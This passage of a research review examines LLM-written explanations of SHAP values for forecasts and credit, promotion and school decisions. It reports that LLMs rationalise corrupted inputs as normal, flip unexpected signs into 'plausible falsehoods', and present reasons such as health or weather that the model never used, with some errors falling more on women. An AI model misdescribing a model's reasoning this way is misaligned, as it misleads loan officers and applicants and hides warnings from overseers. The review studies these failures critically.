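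The judges were also bad at the task. The true error was between 5 and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always gave that answer would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges were with or without text. This isn't surprising, since neither SHAP values nor a text that restates them shows how wrong a forecast is. The task is still a reasonable test for unwarranted confidence, because the text gave the judges almost no reason to be surer of their answers.

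### Text about the wrong week

The placebo experiment used the same task. Some judges saw the text for the right week, some saw a text for a different week, and some saw only the numbers. The right text raised confidence from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = .002), and the wrong text raised it to 3.90, just short of significance (p = .051). Accuracy barely changed in either case. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because a text was present, whatever it contained.

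The wrong text would have described a different forecast and different SHAP values from those in front of the judge, yet average confidence didn't fall, which supports the paper's conclusion that only the presence of text mattered. But the difference between the two kinds of text was too uncertain to rule out an effect of content (p = .12), and the two LLMs responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right text but only to 3.71 with the wrong one. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right text and rose to 4.09 with the wrong one. If only the presence of text mattered, each LLM should have responded about equally to both.

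The "placebo" texts, which were about other weeks, were also partly relevant. The prompt included the model's typical errors, and statements about those would be equally true of any week. A stricter placebo would leave out such statements.

Without text, the judges rated their confidence 3 in 23 of 120 cases and 4 in the other 97. With the right text, they gave a 4 in 224 of 240 cases. The significant increase therefore mostly reflects a fall in the share of 3s from 19% to 6%. LLMs often use rating scales this narrowly. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) summarises research in which LLMs mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100% and used only a few of the available values.

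The right text had almost the same effect as in the first experiment, where confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.92. The two results suggest a small real increase in confidence, at least for these LLMs and these 60 weeks. The ratings were also almost unrelated to whether the answers were right, with a Somers' D of −0.06 without text and 0.00 with the right text.

### Predicting the model and learning from examples

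Another experiment tested whether the judges understood how the model behaved. The researchers changed the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, for example by raising or lowering the previous week's consumption by a quarter, and ran the model again. The judges had to predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5% of the original. The text that some judges were given described the original forecast, so it didn't contain the answer.

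They were right 57.9% of the time with the text and 53.3% without it. Always answering "higher" would have scored 47%. The difference between having the text and not having it wasn't significant (p = .27), but the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit, because the data are compatible with the text multiplying the odds of a right answer by anything from 0.8 to 2.4.

The text hardly changed the judges' average confidence, but it made their ratings a better indicator of which answers were right. Somers' D between confidence and correctness was 0.26 with the text and 0.09 without. With the text, the judges were right in 71% of the answers they rated 5 and 24% of those they rated 3. Without it, the figures were 56% and 41%. This is the most favourable result for written explanations in the five experiments, but one test of the improvement was significant (p = .019) and another was not (p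 = .095). The ratings also measured confidence in understanding the model, not confidence in a forecast.

The fourth experiment tested whether the texts helped judges learn from past examples. The judges studied the five preceding weeks, including each forecast's error, and then estimated the error for a new week. Some saw texts with the five examples, but nobody saw a text for the new week. Accuracy was 40.5% for judges who had seen texts and 36.4% for the others, which again was not a significant difference. Average confidence was 3.57 in both groups.

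Any effect on confidence therefore seems to require a text about the case being judged. Truss and colleagues saw something similar in people, who rated their own understanding lower when the text disappeared.

The abstract's claim that text inflates confidence is stronger than the tables support. The increase was significant in only one of the five experiments, where it was 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

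### Corrupted inputs

The largest effect, which appeared in the last experiment, was on decisions, not confidence. Lukassen and colleagues made a corrupted copy of each week by replacing the household's recent consumption with extreme values. For weeks in the colder part of the year, they set the previous week's consumption to about 51 kilowatt-hours, a fifth below the lowest value in the data. For warmer weeks, they set it to about 328, a fifth above the highest. They changed the six weeks before that in a similar way, then reran the model, recalculated the SHAP values and had the LLMs write new texts.

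The judges labelled each forecast reliable or unreliable according to whether its inputs looked normal. They recognised 30% of the corrupted weeks without text and 15% with it, but the two LLMs differed greatly.

| Judge | Normal weeks called reliable | Corrupted weeks called reliable |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no text | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with text | 96.7% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o, no text | 100% | 95.0% |
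| GPT-4o, with text | 100% | 99.2% |

GPT-4o called nearly everything reliable even without the text, so adding the text could hardly make it miss more corrupted weeks. The result therefore depends almost entirely on DeepSeek-R1, which recognised 33 of 60 corrupted weeks (55%) without the text and 35 of 120 (29%) with it.

The text seems to have mainly made the judge, DeepSeek-R1, much more likely to call any forecast reliable, whereas Lukassen and colleagues write that it reduced the judge's ability to flag unreliable ones. In signal detection terms, the judge's sensitivity, its ability to tell corrupted weeks from normal ones, fell only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.29. Its criterion moved from −0.58 to −1.19, and a lower criterion means a greater tendency to call forecasts reliable. If only the criterion had changed, the share of corrupted weeks it accepted would still have risen from 45% to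 about 69%, close to the actual 71%.

The researchers' own statistical model of both judges supports the same reading. The text multiplied the odds of answering "reliable" by about 3.3 for normal weeks and 3.1 for corrupted ones. They report a significant interaction (p = .002), meaning the effect of text on accuracy depended on the type of week. But a general push towards "reliable" would produce this interaction, because it makes answers about normal weeks more accurate and answers about corrupted weeks less accurate.

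How much harm the push does depends on how common bad inputs are. Half of the weeks in this experiment were corrupted. If judges performed at the same rates but fewer than about 18% of weeks were corrupted, those with text would be right more often overall than those without. An electricity company could still lose money by using the text if its rare bad forecasts were the expensive ones.

The judges wrongly accepted more corrupted weeks with text than without it, but their confidence barely changed, so it was a poor guide to how often they were wrong. Their average confidence on corrupted weeks was 3.82 without text and 3.89 with it. On the corrupted weeks they wrongly accepted, it was 3.96 without text and 3.95 with it. He et al. saw the same combination of more mistakes and similar confidence in people using an LLM agent.

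Lukassen and colleagues labelled the forecast for every normal week as reliable, although some of those forecasts were far off, by as much as 80%. Their experiment therefore tests only whether judges notice strange inputs, and forecasts can also be wrong when the inputs are normal.

### How an accurate text can hide a bad input

Suppose the corrupted week is in January. The judge's list shows that the household used about 51 kilowatt-hours in the previous week and even less in the weeks before that. The SHAP base value is 177, so these numbers should look too low for a house in winter. The SHAP values might show low recent consumption lowering the forecast and the time of year raising it.

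A faithful text could report that the household's low recent use reduced the forecast while the winter season raised it. Both statements would be true of the model and sound like ordinary reasons. But "low" could describe either 51 or 130 kilowatt-hours, so the sentence would omit the raw number that hints at a problem. Including the model's usual margin of error would also be misleading, because that margin came from weeks with normal inputs.

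Lukassen and colleagues had thought that an LLM might recognise the strange consumption from its general knowledge and warn the reader, but the texts presented the misleading contributions as sensible, which they call rationalisation. They had prompted the LLMs to explain why the model made the forecast, but not to check whether the inputs were plausible, and this may partly explain the result. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer LLMs might do better.

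The researchers suggest keeping warnings separate from the text and showing them first. For these inputs, a program could compare each value with the highest and lowest in the training data. That should have caught every corrupted week without an LLM, though subtler corruption would be harder to detect.

The push towards acceptance also appears outside electricity forecasting. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), LLMs judged answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, ordinary plausible explanations shifted their judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. Marusich and colleagues found something comparable in people, who relied on GPT-4o at least as much after reading a neutral text as after reading propaganda.

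### Whether LLMs can stand in for people

Lukassen and colleagues describe their results as behavioural analogues of what happens in people, and they call experiments with human readers the necessary next step. They suspect that the problem is larger in people, who are typically more susceptible to fluent text.

LLM judges can see the same case in every condition, don't get tired, and can make thousands of judgments for little money. But an LLM can easily read a list of nine SHAP values, and the main argument for written explanations is that many people can't. Telling the LLM to answer as a non-expert doesn't remove that skill. The finding that text didn't improve accuracy is therefore weak evidence about people who struggle with plots. The 2,730 judgments also came from only two LLMs, so they are more like two people answering many questions than a large sample of readers.

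Researchers can check LLM judges by having them repeat experiments with known human results. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) did this with a study in which people read explanations of a system's output on whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or a chemical was safe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the system's output in new cases and rated their confidence. The two best of the seven LLMs reproduced six of the nine statistical results. All seven did best on the predictions and worst on confidence. Their poor results on confidence are a serious problem for the claim that text inflates confidence, but the experiments in which judges predicted the model's behaviour are less affected. The seven included a smaller version of GPT-4o, but not GPT-4o itself or DeepSeek-R1.

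A larger check came in November 2026. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, adapted five human studies of explanations for 14 LLMs. They compared only how people and LLMs ranked the types of explanation, because an LLM can get the levels wrong and still get the order right. If $\mu_i$ is the human average for explanation *i* and $\varepsilon_i$ is the LLM's error for it, the order of two explanations is safe whenever

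$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

Suppose people's average confidence is 3.5 with SHAP values alone and 3.7 with added text. If an LLM's ratings are 0.5 too high in both cases, they are still in the right order. But if they are 0.5 too high without text and only 0.2 too high with it, the LLM gives 4.0 and 3.9, which reverses the order.

The average rank correlation between LLMs and people was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. GPT-4o scored 0.62, and DeepSeek-R1 wasn't included. More capable LLMs weren't always better stand-ins for people, since GPT-5 mini scored 0.88 and Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61.

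For the study on reliance, the average correlation was 0.67. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study had only three conditions, and a random ordering of three conditions has a correlation of 0.5 or more half of the time. The study also measured how accurate decisions were, not how often people followed wrong advice. None of the five studies compared SHAP values with and without a written explanation. Kenny and colleagues recommend using LLM judges alongside tests with people, not instead of them.

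Two other checks from autumn 2026 are less encouraging. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compares LLMs with 50 people in a study. The people saw the start of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. They relied on it about 87% of the time when it sounded certain and 9% when it sounded unsure. For Mistral Small, the LLM whose rates were closest to people's, the figures were about 43% and 11%. Its reliance rose with the AI's certainty, but much less than people's did, and its rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Wang and Hu tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the leading LLMs might come closer.

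In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and 48 people to rate explanations, including SHAP values, on eight qualities. The overall correlation between the model's ratings and the people's was 0.69, but this could largely reflect agreement that explanations are clearer than they are useful. The correlation was only 0.20 for how well an explanation helps people trust a model neither too much nor too little. That figure is very rough because each quality had four explanations to compare, but it gives no reason to rely on an LLM's ratings to judge overconfidence.

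It is also unclear whether people would be more or less affected than LLMs. Mistral Small responded less than people to confident wording, which fits the suspicion that the effects are larger in people. But in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study with 3,000 human and 13,600 LLM ratings of answers to common-sense questions, arguments written by LLMs swayed both people and LLMs, but LLMs more strongly. The results may differ because confident phrases and reasons work differently, and a text about SHAP values can contain both.

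Kenny and colleagues' reasoning implies that large differences are more likely to carry over to people than small ones. A rise of 0.1 points in confidence could easily vanish or reverse. The drop in DeepSeek-R1's detection of corrupted weeks, from 55% to 29%, is more likely to carry over, although GPT-4o detected too few corrupted weeks to confirm it. If the effect were as large in people, a study with only about 55 readers in each group, each judging one corrupted week, would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

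## Where the text says something the plot does not

In the electricity experiments, a text could report the SHAP values correctly and still hide a corrupted input. If the LLM instead misreports the SHAP values or adds reasons of its own, a reader may trust a prediction because of something the predictive model never did. A plot beside the text would expose only some of these mistakes.

| Problem | Example | What a SHAP plot would reveal |
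|---|---|---|
| Wrong value, sign or rank | The LLM writes that a short job history hurt an applicant when it helped | The bar has the opposite colour |
| Omitted feature | The LLM leaves out the second-largest contribution | The plot has another long bar |
| Unsupported causal story | The LLM writes that poor health kept a student from concentrating | The size and direction of the contribution, but not the cause |
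| Outside knowledge given as the model's reason | The LLM attributes a forecast to the weather, although the model had no weather data | There is no bar for the weather |

### The applicant who rented his home

Martens and colleagues published the first story that GPT-4 returned for each of their examples, so they didn't pick the loan story for its quality. The applicant was an unemployed 27-year-old man with at least three dependents who wanted to borrow 750 Deutsche Marks for education. GPT-4 wrote that he lived in his own house, although the feature table lists his housing as rent.

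Another apparent mistake is harder to spot. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant "recently took a loan" of 750 marks from a bank, but that amount seems to be the loan he was applying for. The summary at the end of the story lists the "recent credit amount" among the reasons for the rejection.

The two mistakes probably affect confidence differently. Owning a home usually counts in an applicant's favour, so the housing error makes the rejection look slightly less reasonable, if anything, while an extra debt makes it look more reasonable.

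The applicant had repaid his existing credits on time, yet this feature had a negative SHAP value. GPT-4 handled this well, reporting the negative value and writing that the model associated the feature with some risk, which a loan officer could take as a reason to question the model. But the story ends with a remark about the importance the model gives to financial stability and sources of income, and SHAP values for one applicant can't show how important these factors are to the model in general.

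A plot might not have helped anyone catch the housing error. With 20 features, a waterfall plot by default shows nine and combines the other eleven into one row, which could easily include housing. The reader would then need the full table to check it.

### How a program can check the text

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a way to find wrong signs, ranks and values without human graders. One LLM writes a text about the four features with the largest SHAP values. A second LLM receives the text and a list of the model's features, but not the SHAP values. For each feature in the text, it records how important the feature seems to be compared with the others, whether it raised or lowered the output, and what its value was, if the text includes one. An ordinary program then compares these records with the SHAP table and calculates a separate accuracy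 for ranks, signs and values:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{records that match the table}}{\text{all records the second LLM could extract}}$$

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) gives an example of a text about a student that contains three mistakes. The text gives the wrong value for how often the student goes out, describes weekend drinking as raising the prediction when it lowered it, and swaps the ranks of going out and past failures. If the text includes the values of all four features, its sign accuracy and value accuracy are both 3/4. Its rank accuracy is only 2/4, because a swap puts two features in the wrong place.

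To test their check, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values before an LLM wrote about them. The check flagged all 60 of the resulting texts, but this was an easy test, because most of the texts must have contained several errors and the check only had to find one. It also flagged eight of 60 texts that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of those contained a mistake or an ambiguous sentence, so people make these mistakes too, and the check raised one false alarm in 53 correct texts.

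The formula ignores whatever the text leaves out, so an LLM can avoid value errors by writing "low savings" instead of giving the amount. Omissions need a separate measure, such as the share of the total absolute SHAP value that belongs to features the text mentions. In *NEURON* (2026), which evaluates a system that explains clinical predictions, this share was 94.2%.

A text can leave out something important even when it covers a high share of the total SHAP value, and it can mislead readers when it covers less. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five SHAP values for an electricity forecast. The LLM's text mentions the previous week's use (+12.34), the time of year (−8.12) and a public holiday (+2.89), which make up 73% of the total when signs are ignored. It leaves out the household's use two weeks earlier (−5.21) and three weeks earlier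 (+3.45). The LLM therefore included the smallest of the five contributions and omitted two larger ones, perhaps because a holiday is easier to write about.

The omission also makes another sentence in the text misleading. The LLM wrote that when recent use is high, the model predicts that it will stay high. But the household's use two weeks earlier was also above the base value of 152 kilowatt-hours, yet it lowered the forecast. Readers who add the three contributions in the text to the base value would get about 159, well below the forecast of 175.44. Adding all five printed SHAP values instead gives 157.35, so the example presumably leaves out the contributions of other weeks. A waterfall plot of all the features would have accounted for the whole forecast.

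Causal stories are much harder to check. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues prompted an LLM to suggest why each feature might have mattered. In one example, fouls lower a football team's predicted chance of winning an award because people don't appreciate aggressive play. Nothing in the SHAP table can confirm or refute that. The researchers tried to measure the plausibility of such statements by their perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 assumptions that they deliberately made less reasonable. But it didn't rise consistently when LLMs wrote texts from falsified SHAP values, probably because the LLMs gave plausible reasons for the false values. Even a reliable measure of plausibility wouldn't show whether the model had used a given reason.

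### Mistakes that make predictions look sensible

Many of these errors aren't random, so they won't necessarily make some predictions look better and others look worse. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the sign of every SHAP value in the prompt, as well as the order of importance. LLMs that faithfully copied the false signs would have matched the original signs in at most about 4% of cases, but the four LLMs tested, all from 2024, matched them in 15 to 31%. They seem to have "corrected" claims that made no sense, such as that a team's goals reduced its chance of an award.

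A SHAP value with an unexpected sign can indicate that something is wrong with the model or the data. If an LLM's explanation replaces that sign with a more plausible one, the reader loses the warning and gains a reason for confidence that the plot would not have given. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the explanation to decide whether to trust a prediction.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often this happens with unaltered SHAP values. Five LLMs each wrote 400 texts about unfavourable decisions on loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. Each text had to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values.

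| LLM | Values right | Signs right | Ranks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 17 signs wrong in total, so at most 4% of its texts contained a wrong sign. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got more than a quarter of its signs wrong. Stronger LLMs than any of these were available by late 2026 and may well make fewer mistakes. But the small models did worst, and a bank that doesn't want to send customers' data to another company might run a small model on its own computers.

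In 86% of the sign errors, the LLM presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3% of the helpful features this way, compared with 51 to 59% for the two small models.

Many of the errors in the loan data involved features that sound bad but had helped the applicant, such as a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 to 94% of cases. A loan officer would probably want to know why a critical credit history helped an applicant, but would see nothing odd in an explanation that wrongly said it hurt.

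LLMs also invented reasons when there were none in the SHAP values. For a third of the students, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing, even though the system assigned them to remedial classes. This would look puzzling on a plot, but two of the LLMs explained it by describing strengths as risks, and told students who had never failed a class about their past "challenges". Three LLMs brought a student's health into the explanation, although they were told in the prompt that the model hadn't used it. GPT-4o mini, for example, wrote that very bad health could affect a student's ability to focus. This presents outside knowledge as part of the model's reasoning, and GPT-4 had written almost the same sentence about another student for Martens and colleagues.

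These errors affect some groups more than others. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Because more women than men had that much experience, GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Repeated checking can remove many mistakes. A study by He and Martens started with 100 texts by a DeepSeek model from early 2025, chosen from the worst of four runs. About 96% of the signs and 90% of the ranks were right, but 31 of the texts contained at least one error because each text made many claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then revised the texts using the errors found by an automatic check. After two rounds, the number of texts in which the check found errors fell from 30 to three.

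When He and Martens added another LLM that looked for awkward transitions and poor flow, 25 to 28 texts still had errors at the end. This LLM sometimes advised reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense. These versions also kept revising texts that were already correct, which gave them more chances to introduce mistakes. Still, the result suggests that trying to make a text read better can make it less faithful.

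All of these LLMs received the SHAP values as text. An LLM that works from a picture of a plot can also misread the picture, so these error rates don't apply to it. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, participants read texts by the most accurate of several LLMs that worked from pictures, so someone who uses a different LLM may get less accurate texts.

### Why a good score doesn't justify confidence

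Developers often combine accuracy with other qualities in a single score. Zytek and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the texts that Explingo produced. It gave each text 1 point if it was accurate and 0 if it wasn't. For completeness, it gave 2 points to a text that covered every feature in the prompt with its value and direction, 1 if some of those details were missing, and 0 if a whole feature was missing. It also rated from 0 to 4 how well the style matched the user's samples, and a formula based on length gave up to 4 points for conciseness. The total was

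$$G = 4A + 2C + F + S$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* completeness, *F* fluency (the match in style) and *S* conciseness. Each part can contribute 4 points, so the maximum is 16.

The grader was fairly reliable on simple cases. It agreed with people's accuracy labels on 48 of 50 test texts, though it marked one of the 16 inaccurate texts as accurate. Completeness covers only the features in the prompt, so a text about two features of a house can get full marks even if the model used 79.

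With the basic prompt and no sample texts, Explingo scored a perfect 4 for accuracy but only 11.3 overall. Adding one handwritten sample and three computer-generated ones raised the total to 15.0, while accuracy fell to 3.8. Some of that drop may be grading error, since the grader marked at least one correct text about a mushroom as inaccurate. But the scoring system clearly allows gains in style to outweigh a loss of accuracy. These results are from 2024, so they provide little evidence about current LLMs, but any score that adds accuracy and style can rise while accuracy falls.

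*From XAI to Stories* raises a more basic doubt about quality scores. Lukassen and colleagues collected 660 texts about forecasts of the French household's electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the LLM, the prompt style and whether the LLM received feature attributions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded every text from 1 to 5.

| What the LLM received | Accuracy | Relevance to lay readers | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
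|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, inputs and SHAP values | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| Forecast and inputs only | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

Feature attributions made a significant difference only to the score for experts, and that difference was small. Without them, an LLM had data showing that the household had used a lot of electricity the week before, but not whether this had raised the forecast, so any reasons it gave for the forecast were guesses. Its text still scored almost the same for lay readers, although that score was supposed to reflect whether they could understand the reasons for the forecast. The graders also had instructions not to penalise a text for omitting information that the LLM never received. A 4.49 for accuracy therefore means that the text reported its inputs correctly, though it may still have misdescribed the forecasting model.

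The accuracy score also did not reflect whether the forecast was right. In the three weeks the researchers used, the best forecasting model was off by about 8% on average and the worst by about 31%. Texts about their forecasts scored 4.56 and 4.50 for accuracy, not a significant difference. Lay readers' relevance scores did differ, at 4.53 and 4.12, possibly because the prompts included each model's track record.

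A text can describe a wrong prediction perfectly, so we should not expect a measure of faithfulness to show whether the prediction is right. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) describes a similar problem with AI systems that answer questions about images, where existing measures of explanation quality poorly predicted whether the answers were right.

Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the texts and not their usefulness. Their later experiments with LLM readers suggest that a method can score well on quality without helping readers judge a forecast.

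### Do readers notice?

A reader with the plot beside the text could quickly catch a wrong sign. Martens and colleagues surveyed 36 data scientists who had the plot, and five objected that the stories make assumptions that aren't necessarily correct. One wrote that a story was "postulating beyond the facts". So at least some experts notice when an LLM adds reasons. But Martens and colleagues had asked for general comments, not for mistakes, so the other 31 may have missed the assumptions, or noticed them and not minded.

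The lay readers had a table of features but no plot, and some complained that the stories covered too few features. This suggests that people can notice omissions when they have the full list, although these readers still found nearly all the stories convincing.

Other experiments give mixed hints about whether readers would notice such a mismatch. Readers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues seem to have noticed some contradictions within a text, but comparing a text with a plot takes more work. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, most people spent an extra second or two on the SHAP pages with text, which is not enough time to compare several sentences with the bars. The data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues missed most of the problems in their charts, even without any text to distract them.

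Researchers could measure this by planting one known error in each text and asking people to find it, with and without the plot. The plot should help a lot with wrong signs and ranks but much less with invented causes, because a bar showing that poor health lowers a prediction is consistent with any explanation of why health matters.

Zytek and colleagues suggest having a program grade each text before anyone sees it and show the ordinary plot instead if the score is too low. If the program grades accuracy strictly, it should stop most texts with wrong signs or values without relying on readers to notice the errors. But a causal story that agrees with every SHAP value could still get through.
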